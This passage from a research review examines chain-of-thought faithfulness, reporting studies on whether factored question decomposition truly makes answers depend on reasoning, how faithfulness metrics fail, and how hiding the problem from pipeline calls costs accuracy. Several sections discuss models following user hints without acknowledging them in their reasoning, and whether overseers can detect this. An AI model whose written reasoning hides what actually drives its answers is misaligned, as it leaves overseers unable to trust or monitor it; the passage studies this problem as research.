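This supports the objection's claim about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't suggest that the effect was very large in the 2023 experiment. Bentham and colleagues compared different models and tasks, all with free-form chains, and accuracy ranged from around 20% to over 90%. The three procedures in the 2023 experiment used one model and the same questions, and their accuracies differed by at most 4.2 points. If the percentage of changed answers shifted by one point for each point of accuracy, that gap would account for about 4 of the 24 points by which factored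 decomposition beats chain-of-thought on corruption.

### Five ways of prompting one model

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared prompting methods on a single model, a compressed version of Llama 2 70B. This is closer to the 2023 comparison. Their five methods were:

- ordinary chain-of-thought
- self-consistency, in which the model writes ten chains and the most common answer wins
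- Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output
- question decomposition
- SEA-CoT, their own method, which also takes the most common of ten answers but then selects the chain that best fits the question and that answer

The question decomposition follows least-to-most prompting, which keeps the problem in context, so it is closer to CoT decomposition than to factored decomposition. The questions came from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and QASC, whose eight-choice science questions take several facts to answer.

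The researchers reworded the reasoning, planted mistakes in it and edited the questions to see whether the reasoning reflected the edits. They also measured how much the reasoning helped in training a much smaller model. Like Radhakrishnan and colleagues, they scaled their results to between 0 and 1 and averaged them, so their overall ranking also depends on the choice of weights. SEA-CoT had the highest average, ahead of question decomposition.

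SEA-CoT did not score highest when the researchers planted mistakes. Yeo and colleagues noticed that Self-Refine was weak at the tasks but scored high on this test, and attributed the high score to a greater tendency to change its output. They describe SEA-CoT's lower score as a consequence of its having the highest accuracy. This is the objection's explanation, applied to different prompting methods. They based it on a pattern in their results and ran no experiment to check it.

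Another of their results shows that sensitivity can change without accuracy. On StrategyQA, they kept the majority answers fixed and varied only how they selected a chain to go with each answer. Planted mistakes changed 61.2% of answers with the selection method in SEA-CoT, 62.2% with a random choice, and 70.8% when they chose the chain that shared the most key words with the question and answer. Since the original answers were the same each time, so was their accuracy. Something about the chosen chains made the model more or less likely to follow an error in them. (These rates are far above those of the 2023 experiment, partly because Yeo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 plant the mistakes and check that each would lead to a different answer.)

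They also ran a pilot study on whether separating the explanation from the answer makes it more faithful. In one setup, a language model wrote an explanation and a second model, trained for the task, answered from the question and the explanation. In the other, a single model learned to produce both. To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different question and measured how far performance fell. The single model scored higher on faithfulness on both question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The researchers suggest that a model can better match its explanation to its answer when it writes both.

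The pilot is a reason not to assume that separation always strengthens the link between reasoning and answer, but it provides little evidence about isolated subquestions. Factored decomposition divides the work between contexts and uses the same model in all of them, whereas the pilot used two models. The model that wrote the explanation also saw the whole question, so the pilot did not isolate anything from a misleading remark. The measure is also linked to accuracy, because performance can fall a long way only if the original explanations were helping. The test therefore favours setups with helpful explanations.

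### Results that lower accuracy cannot explain

The hint tests measure lost accuracy instead of changed answers, so a method gains nothing from switching answers at random. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition lost less than half as much accuracy as either of the other procedures. This suggests that uncertainty isn't the main reason for its high scores, since an uncertain model should, if anything, be easier to sway.

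Factored decomposition had slightly less accuracy to lose, but adjusting for this changes little. It lost 11% of the accuracy it had without the hint, while chain-of-thought lost 25% and CoT decomposition lost 34%. The co-author who pointed out the problem with counting mistakes also considered hint tests less vulnerable to it. The result from this hint is the strongest evidence that factored decomposition's advantage is more than a side effect of lower accuracy. However, it comes from only one of the two hints, since the other, the pattern of As, showed no clear difference between the procedures.

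However, Zaman and Srivastava caution against relying on the hint tests alone and recommend adding tests that corrupt the reasoning or trace how a cause affects the answer. Dropping the truncation and corruption results would avoid one problem, but no remaining test would detect when a model ignores its reasoning.

The other main piece of evidence comes from CoT decomposition, which had almost the same accuracy as chain-of-thought but far higher corruption sensitivity. Lower accuracy cannot explain this difference, but the format or the way the researchers planted the mistakes might.

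On at least one measure, faithfulness falls as uncertainty rises. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used a language model to map which steps in a chain logically support each later step and the answer. They then measured how much the tested model's predictions depended on earlier steps outside that support, and counted this dependence as unfaithful. Across five open models, two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts, the final step was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 means the two always rise together.

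A hesitant method would look worse on that measure, the opposite of what the objection predicts for changed answers. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between either unfaithfulness measure and whether the answer was correct, and no clear link between uncertainty and the faithfulness of the whole chain. They studied free-form chains, so their results do not show how factored decomposition would score.

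Human judgements give another comparison. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Their counts work out as follows:

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 48% |

The experts labelled reasoning unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong, so errors did not make reasoning look more faithful to them. The pattern can reverse when models are compared with each other. On algebra problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B was right more often than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had a larger share of unfaithful chains (26% against 22%). The experts could not see the models' internal computation, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their labels may therefore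 partly reflect how plausible the reasoning was, and wrong answers tend to come with less plausible reasoning.

### What each test covers

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives three conditions for faithful reasoning that help show what the 2023 tests leave out. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer (*A*) passes from the prompt (*P*) into the chain of thought (*C*) and from the chain to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer.

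**Sufficiency** means that the chain contains enough information to determine the answer. Formally, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, which means that knowing the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.

**Completeness** means that the chain captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer. The conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, so someone who knows the chain learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.

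**Necessity** means that the answer depends causally on the chain, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues argue that a faithful chain must meet all three conditions, because it can meet any one of them and still fail another. A chain may contain enough information to determine the answer even if it didn't cause the model to give that answer. A model may also need its chain to reach the answer while still following a hint that the chain omits.

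The truncation and corruption tests check whether the answer depends on the chain, while the hint tests mainly check whether the chain is complete. If a user's suggestion changes the answer directly and the chain never mentions it, the chain is incomplete because the prompt still holds information about the answer that the chain lacks.

A hint can also affect the answer through the chain, and the three conditions do not detect this. Suppose the user's suggestion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the model then picks B because of that argument. All three conditions hold: the chain determines the answer, the chain causes it, and knowing the suggestion does not help someone who has read the chain predict the answer. But the chain does not show why the argument was one-sided. The definition of completeness misses this effect, while the accuracy lost in the hint tests includes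 it along with the direct effect.

None of the 2023 tests measures sufficiency, which is whether the reasoning alone determines the answer. The decompositions may do worse on this than free-form chains of thought. For example, the founding dates 1996 and 2004 do not determine an answer for someone who has not read the question, because it could be about which band formed first or which formed last. A free-form chain in the style of the worked examples ends by naming its answer. In the factored decomposition about vampires, the subanswers did not determine the answer even for someone who knew the question.

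Adding sufficiency to the combined score could therefore narrow the gap. In the worst case for factored decomposition, it would score 0 on sufficiency and chain-of-thought would score 1. With stretched scores and equal weights, factored decomposition would then average 0.75 and chain-of-thought 0.34. Factored decomposition would still lead with equal weights, but no longer with every choice of weights.

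Jia and colleagues also found that measures built on these definitions can be misleading. They compared two reasoning models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models, used as judges, classified 89.4% of the chains from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. One measure of necessity compared each model's answer probabilities with and without access to its chain. It ranked the two models in the wrong order, because removing the chain had a smaller effect on Qwen3-8B. This comparison resembles the start of a truncation curve, where the model answers with none of its reasoning. The result does not show how often such measures fail, because it covers only two models and uses acknowledgement of a hint as the standard.

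In another experiment, a similar measure of completeness varied strongly with the model's certainty in its answer. This is further evidence that certainty can distort a faithfulness score, though not always in the same direction. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the chain of thought varied less.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, tested a range of existing measures on tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. This let them label the faithfulness of 3,066 chains from ten models without relying on how plausible the reasoning looked. Most measures performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure on whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70%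 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different measure did best on individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.59, and neither worked well outside its own setting.

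## Why isolated calls lose accuracy and what restores it

Factored decomposition scored 3.8 points lower than CoT decomposition in the 2023 experiment, but the experiment cannot show how much of that loss came from hiding the original question and how much from using several calls. Separating the two effects would require running the same calls with and without the original question in the later ones.

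Bu and colleagues ran this comparison on their own pipelines, which differ from factored decomposition in ways that affect how much accuracy is lost. In those pipelines, including the problem in every call usually restored more than half of the lost accuracy.

### The decomposition tax

Each pipeline is a fixed sequence of calls to one model, and each call has its own instructions. The first call receives the problem and the last call gives the answer. Bu and colleagues compare four arrangements:

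| Arrangement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Strict | The problem in the first call, then only the previous call's output |
| Full | The previous call's output and the original problem in every later call |
| One call re-grounded | The same as strict, except that one chosen later call also includes the problem |
| Single call | The whole problem, to solve in one chain-of-thought |

Re-grounding means showing a later call the original problem again. The decomposition tax is the accuracy, in percentage points, that a pipeline gains when every call is re-grounded:

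> decomposition tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)
>
> tax on one call = accuracy(only that call re-grounded) − accuracy(strict)

The strict and full versions use the same model, calls, instructions and length limit. To re-ground a call, the researchers add the problem under a heading and leave the instructions exactly as they were. (Those instructions include a statement that the model does not have the original problem, which is then untrue. If this confuses a model, the measured tax is a little too small.)

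The experiment covers 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters, from nine organisations. The problems come from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of the GSM8K word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Each combination of model, pipeline and problem set uses 200 problems, so each estimate of the tax is typically uncertain by about ±5.5 points.

The main pipeline has four calls. The model first lists the numerical quantities and the question, then turns that list into arithmetic expressions, and uses the remaining calls to work out and report the answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the largest tax in the main set of tests, at 40.5 points on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of those problems with the strict version, 55.5% with the full version and 79.5% in a single call. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline with the standard length limit, 17 had a tax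 clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

The tax can also be compared with everything the strict pipeline loses relative to a single call:

> share restored = (full − strict) ÷ (single call − strict)

For Gemma 3 12B this is 40.5 ÷ 64.5, or 63%. The median was also 63% across the 322 comparisons in which a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points. In these pipelines, hiding the problem typically lowered accuracy more than splitting the work did, but splitting the work also lowered it. Even with the problem in every call, the main pipeline was 12 points less accurate than a single call on average, and did better in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

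The single-call figures are sometimes too low, because a model could reach the length limit before it finished. Where that happened, the true gap is larger and re-grounding restored a smaller share of it.

### How a handover loses a problem

An invented word problem shows how this can happen without any call making an obvious mistake:

> Mara has 60 stamps. Ben has 12 fewer than twice as many as Mara. Ben gives a quarter of his stamps to Ines. How many stamps does Ines get?

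Ben has 2 × 60 − 12 = 108 stamps, so Ines gets 27. Suppose the first call's instructions are to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The model might write:

> Quantities: 60 stamps, 12 stamps, twice, a quarter. Question: how many stamps does Ines get?

The list is correct and follows the instructions, but it leaves out who has 60 stamps, what to subtract the 12 from, and whose stamps Ines gets a quarter of. In the second call, the model has to guess, and might write (60 + 12) × 2 ÷ 4. It would then correctly work this out as 36 in the third call and report 36 in the last. The later calls wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of them includes the original problem.

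There are two ways to prevent this. One is to instruct the model in the first call to list the relationships between the quantities as well, so that the list includes "Ben: 12 fewer than twice Mara's" and "Ines: a quarter of Ben's". The other is to include the original problem in the second call, so that the model can read the relationships there. Either way, the model has enough information in the second call to write (2 × 60 − 12) ÷ 4 and get 27.

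### Evidence that the missing content matters

Re-grounding makes a prompt longer as well as more informative, and the extra length alone might change how a model behaves. To test this on GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues added a placebo copy of the problem, with every word, or every word but one, replaced by a blank and the layout and word count unchanged. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models. On one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the placebo was longer than the real problem, so its failure to improve accuracy there cannot be explained by too little added length.

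They did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 40.5 points. They also did not test the strict pipeline with the same amount of extra computation used for something else, such as a second attempt. The placebo rules out length as the cause on GSM-Hard, but it does not show that re-grounding is the best use of the extra computation.

They also tried showing the model only part of the problem. They had predicted that half of the words would recover at least 30% of the lost accuracy, but half recovered almost none of it on any of the three models. Three quarters of the words recovered 40%, 31% and 15%. This may be because a few missing words can make a problem unsolvable. In the stamp problem, for example, nobody can work out how many stamps Ben has without the words "fewer than twice", even if the rest of the text is there. A summary that keeps most of a problem may therefore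 be nearly as bad as one that keeps only the numbers.

The most useful evidence comes from changing the instructions for one call. In a pipeline with three calls, Bu and colleagues varied what that call had to pass on and whether the model wrote it as prose or as a list. These are the taxes for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in points:

| What the call had to pass on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
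| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

When the model wrote a list, asking it to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the tax from 36.5 to 7.0 points. The same request lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. When the model wrote prose, the request lowered the tax by only 7 points. This may be because it is hard to write sentences about quantities without saying how they are related, while a list can easily leave this out.

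The 36.5-point figure also depends on how the instructions are worded. All four versions in the table refer to "numerical quantities", which may suit some mathematics problems poorly. When the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from the instructions for the three-call list pipeline, the tax fell by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had one, so some of the largest taxes may come from instructions that fit the task poorly. After the same change to a four-call pipeline, four of the five models tested still had a tax.

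### Where re-grounding helps

Repeating the problem in every call takes up space, so a developer might want to re-ground only one call. The earliest possible call seems a natural choice because everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the first handover kept the relationships and the second dropped them. They re-grounded either the call that wrote the lossy message or the one that received it.

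Re-grounding the call that received the message worked better than re-grounding the call that wrote it, for all seven models on both problem sets. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the receiving call restored 23.5 of the 25 points that re-grounding every call restored. Re-grounding the writing call lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.5 points, and it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by between 0.5 and 7 points. It probably did not help because the writing call already had a good restatement of the problem, and its instructions still told the model to pass on only the quantities and the question.

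When the lossy handover came first, both calls that the researchers could re-ground came after it, and re-grounding either one helped about equally. They had wrongly predicted that re-grounding the earlier call would help more.

A broader prediction by Bu and colleagues also failed. They expected a call to lose accuracy after a lossy handover if it had to output an expression immediately, but not if the model could first reason and work out what was missing. They recorded their predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of these predictions differed from those of a simpler rule that considered only the handover. Three of the four were wrong, and the fourth test was void.

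One of the new pipelines contained two equally lossy handovers. These are the points that re-grounding restored at the call after each one, on GSM-Hard:

| Model | Model had to answer immediately | Model could reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The order is the opposite of what the rule predicted. The calls with room to reason were also the ones that solved the problem, so the missing information may matter most where the model does most of the solving. The experiment cannot separate the effect of room to reason from the effect of solving the problem. In practice, developers should therefore re-ground one call at a time and measure the result. The experiment also suggests caution about factored decomposition. Its isolated calls let the model reason step by step before it gives a subanswer,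 but that reasoning does not replace a missing fact.

Re-grounded calls can match uninterrupted reasoning if the model has been trained for them. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to work in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, a program clears the context and starts the next chunk with the original question and the last part of the previous chunk. With up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, this model matched or beat one trained to reason in a single growing context. The carried-over text can be half a chunk long, far more than the short lists in Bu and colleagues' pipelines. The question, the long carry-over and the training might each have helped, but the result does not show how much each contributed because they were combined.

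### Newer models

Bu and colleagues also tested three newer models: Google's Gemma 4 12B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. All three still lost accuracy on MATH-500 when the later calls did not include the problem. In this table, the full accuracy of each newer model is its strict accuracy plus its tax:

| Model | Strict | Full | Single call | Tax | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
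| Gemma 3 12B (older) | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 | 63% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 | 87% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 | 65% |

Gemma 4 12B solved three times as many problems as its predecessor in the strict pipeline, but its tax was only 3.5 points lower because its accuracy rose almost as much in the full pipeline. The three newer models averaged a tax of 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older ones. The result for Granite is the least certain because it fell just short of significance under the stricter of the two corrections for multiple testing.

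For gpt-oss-20B and Gemma 4 12B, hiding the problem explains nearly all of the gap between the strict pipeline and a single call. When every call included the problem, splitting the work lowered these two models' accuracy by only about 4 points.

The causes of the tax also seem to have changed. In the older models, a lossy handover raised the tax on MATH-500 by an average of 12.4 points, and requiring the next call to answer immediately raised it by 7.0. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 1.3 and 14.3. This model was evidently better at handling a poor message when it could reason before answering, although it still needed the original problem.

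### Why factored decomposition should lose less

None of these figures estimates how much accuracy factored decomposition loses. In the strict pipelines, even the last call omits the problem, whereas in factored decomposition only the calls that answer subquestions omit it. The model writes and updates the list of subquestions with the problem in context, so it can include the relevant relationships in each one. For the stamp problem, it could ask, "Mara has 60 stamps and Ben has 12 fewer than twice as many. How many does Ben have?" An isolated call can answer that without the rest of the problem.

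Factored decomposition already gives the model the original question again in the recomposition call, but only after the isolated calls may have lost accuracy. The model might then notice that a subanswer does not fit the question, though its instructions to defer to the subanswers limit what it can correct.

The difference matters a great deal on multiple-choice questions like those in the 2023 experiment. When Bu and colleagues tested their method on MMLU exam questions, the first call dropped the answer choices. The last call then had to produce a letter without the text of the choices, and the researchers excluded the results. Factored decomposition avoids this failure because its recomposition call includes the choices.

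The strict pipelines omit earlier outputs as well as the original problem. Each call includes only the output immediately before it, while factored decomposition collects every subanswer for the last call. If Bu and colleagues had kept all the earlier outputs in context, including the original problem might have improved accuracy less.

Mathematics may also be especially difficult, since one missing relationship can make a problem unsolvable. The researchers had comparable results for only one other task, LastLetter, from two models with two pipelines each. Averaged over these four comparisons, the tax was 19.5 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on LastLetter. This is too little evidence to estimate a typical tax outside mathematics, but the difference is a good reason not to apply the 40.5-point figure to general-knowledge questions.

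The cause of the accuracy loss is more likely to generalize than its size. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found subquestions that made no sense without the original question. These subquestions lacked necessary information, as does a list given without the relationships between its items, so missing content probably caused some of the accuracy loss in their work too.

### What re-grounding may do to faithfulness

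Re-grounding would probably undo some of the faithfulness that isolation was meant to provide. This is an inference from how the procedures work, since no published study seems to have measured faithfulness in the same pipeline with and without re-grounding. In a re-grounded call, the model would draw each subanswer from *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *q*ᵢ), where *q* is the original question and *q*ᵢ is the subquestion. This differs from CoT decomposition only in leaving out the earlier subquestions and subanswers.

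A user's wrong suggestion would then be back in context while the model writes each subanswer. A re-grounded version might therefore lose more accuracy than factored decomposition, which lost 9.2 points with the suggestion, but less than CoT decomposition, which lost 29.1. Lai and Huang's experiment with strange pictures is consistent with this, since most of their models did worse when the call that described the picture also included the misleading text.

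*CASE* offers the nearest measurement of ignored reasoning, although everything in it happens in one context. The researchers let Llama 3.1 8B write its chain of thought normally, then blocked the model's access to the question while it gave the answer. The answer choices stayed available. They measured early answering in much the same way as truncation sensitivity, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100:

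| Science questions | Accuracy, question visible | Accuracy, question hidden | Early answering, visible | Early answering, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.2% | 93.4% | 2.9 | 26.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.2% | 84.4% | 8.7 | 29.5 |

Hiding the question made the answer depend much more on the reasoning and changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Showing it again would presumably reverse the effect. But part of this greater dependence is almost automatic, because when the reasoning is cut short and the question is hidden, the model has little information left to answer from. The result applies only to the final answer, where factored decomposition already includes the question, and not to the subanswers.

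How the question is hidden also matters. Blocking access to the question leaves intact the model's internal record of the reasoning, which it formed while the question was visible. Deleting the question and starting again from the remaining text is more like making a separate call. *CASE* compares the two methods in a model with extra training. On ARC-Easy, the early-answering score was 3.7 with the question visible, 6.6 with it deleted and 28.1 with access blocked. In a second test, replacing the whole chain with dots changed 7.8%, 37.4% and 63.6% of answers in the same three conditions. Both methods made the model depend more on its reasoning in both tests, but blocking had a much larger effect.

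Training may let a model keep the question in context without encouraging it to bypass its reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained models by rewarding correct answers and tried several ways to stop that training from strengthening the direct path from prompt to answer. In one method, only the reasoning text directly contributes to parameter updates. They trained a model this way on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training. But by the looser of two measures, its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while the rate for the other model fell during training. An overseer would therefore have a better chance of noticing the hint's influence.

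A simpler approach is to leave the question in context and tell the model to use only the subanswers, as *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does in a recomposition prompt. However, Somov and colleagues found that models do not always follow similar instructions.

For factored decomposition, asking for more complete subquestions seems a safer first step than re-grounding, which puts the problem back into the isolated calls. In the list pipeline, asking for subquestions that keep relationships restored most of the accuracy that Gemma 3 12B had lost, without re-grounding the later calls. The call that writes the subquestions would still have to leave out the user's opinion while keeping everything the model needs. A developer could also re-ground the isolated calls with the problem but without the user's remarks. That would work only if the misleading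 part is easy to recognise and remove, which is rarely true of a pattern in the worked examples or a slanted description of the facts.

### Training a model to write down what it needs

The other remedy is to train the model to write reasoning that contains everything a later call needs. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model write a chain of thought with the question in context, then predict the answer from the chain alone. The training rewards chains that make the correct answer more likely. For a problem about two frogs, the untrained model set up an equation for the smaller frog's weight and stopped, while the trained model calculated both the weight and the required difference. Across five sets of problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.6% after this training, compared with 70.2% for a version trained and tested with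 the question visible. The loss was 6.2 points on GSM8K (57.1% against 63.3%) and 13.2 on MMLU (55.5% against 68.7%), but on ARC-Challenge the model did slightly better without the question (79.9% against 78.6%). Damaging the chain lowered the accuracy of the model that answered from the chain alone by an average of 8.9 points more than the other version's, so its answers depended more on the written reasoning. Viteri and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning is fully faithful, because the model could still work out an answer while reading the question and then write a chain that leads to it. A misleading remark in the question could also influence the chain, since the model sees the whole question when it writes.

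## Tasks on which isolated calls gain accuracy

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy in the 2023 experiment, and accuracy also fell when Bu and colleagues hid the problem from later calls. On some other tasks, separate contexts raise accuracy. Some of the studies that show this also measured cost, but none measured faithfulness.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% per step, 1,000 steps succeed only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with an even chance of success:

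> steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy makes a large difference to a long task.

Voting is one way to get that improvement. If three independent calls attempt each step and the majority wins, the step fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

> success per step = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.999997

Voting on each step raises the chance of success over 1,000 steps from 37% to 99.7%. Small steps make voting practical because two calls can easily agree on a single move but are unlikely to write the same 1,000 moves in a row.

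### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move its own call to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. Each step works as follows:

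1. A program fills in a fixed template with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. At least three separate calls receive this text. In each, the model gives the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any output that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and requests another.
4. The program accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other.
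5. The accepted position goes into the template for the next step.

The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and keeps alternating. The system completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error.

A plain majority of three would probably have failed. If the wrong votes all go to one alternative, which is the worst case, a rule that requires a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability *p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). At 99.9% accuracy per call, the rules compare as follows:

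| Rule for each step | Errors per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0% |
| Majority of three | 3 in a million | 99.7% | 4% |
| Lead of three votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Three votes per step come to more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest outputs in the first round were 256 tokens long, so the model must have written at least roughly 800 million tokens. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because its projected cost was by far the lowest of the proprietary models they tested, and they estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars. Longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. At this accuracy, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three.

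Giving each call more steps would be expensive. With 1,000 steps per call, only 37% of calls would get every step right, so each correct vote would cost about 2.7 times as much per step. With 10,000, it would cost about 22,000 times as much.

Unlike the calls in factored decomposition, every call in this system includes the goal and rules of the puzzle, so the model always has the question. It lacks the history of earlier moves, but the current position and the last move are enough to determine the next one. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model had nothing to plan. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the model also chose how to split the problem. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

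The Hanoi result does not show how much isolation contributed by itself, because the new system also used voting and discarded suspect outputs. In addition, the comparison with a single context comes from earlier work on other models. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's account of its project, describes those models as failing completely beyond about eight disks.

### When votes go wrong together

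The table assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model always gets the same one step in 1,000 wrong and never errs on the others. Its per-step accuracy is still 99.9%, but every vote on that step is wrong and the task always fails. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when errors are correlated, adding voters reduces the error rate only to a floor.

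Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, some steps were much harder than others. Step 10,241, for example, took 18 votes. The model sometimes read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and made an illegal move. Some of these wrong answers gave different final positions, so they did not count as votes for the same answer.

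Discarding suspect outputs was meant to prevent such clusters of errors. Outputs longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long output, the model tried to move a disk that was underneath another, found three "legal" moves where there should have been one, and went in circles until it reached the length limit. Bad formatting was also a warning sign. When badly formatted outputs were repaired instead of discarded, more steps had wrong answers in both of the first two votes.

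### Hiding old mistakes

Sinha and colleagues come closer to testing isolation alone. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

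The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the problem. With more wrong totals in the history, even larger models made more errors later on, although the test counted only whether each new addition was correct. Google's Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better with shorter windows. Majority voting with the history still in place helped only a little.

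Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be due to training that rewards success at the task and to the removal of earlier reasoning from the context. Hiding old mistakes may help such models less.

Removing the history also makes the model depend more on the state it carries forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that blocks of added text damaged a counter the model copied from step to step far more than they damaged the work within each step. The Hanoi system guards against this by having its calls vote on the new position as well as the move.

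### The same problem among irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it contains no mistakes. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems under four conditions: alone, together with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second turn of a chat about unrelated problems. These are the results on 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

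| Condition | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 74.5% (28,771) | 72.7% (9,240) | 73.8% (24,180) | 82.8% (23,090) | 74.8% (29,615) |
| With a second problem | 62.4% (20,165) | 52.8% (5,635) | 64.0% (17,408) | 67.0% (13,653) | 65.0% (19,630) |
| After Shakespeare | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (6,252) | 64.0% (11,876) | 80.3% (19,879) | 70.8% (23,380) |
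| Second chat turn | 67.0% (17,404) | 71.0% (7,530) | 69.3% (19,831) | 82.5% (21,693) | 72.8% (30,421) |

All five models were most accurate when given the problem alone. Adding a second problem lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points, adding the plays by 5.7, and adding the earlier chat turn by 3.2. On graduate-level science questions, the average losses were 6.2, 5.8 and 4.4 points, in the same order, but the models varied widely. With the plays, gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points and Gemini lost none. Token counts for the two-problem prompts are per problem.

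The two-problem condition is the most relevant to decomposition because it compares answering independent questions in one context with answering each in a separate context. Each problem was complete as written, so separating them removed no information the model needed to answer them.

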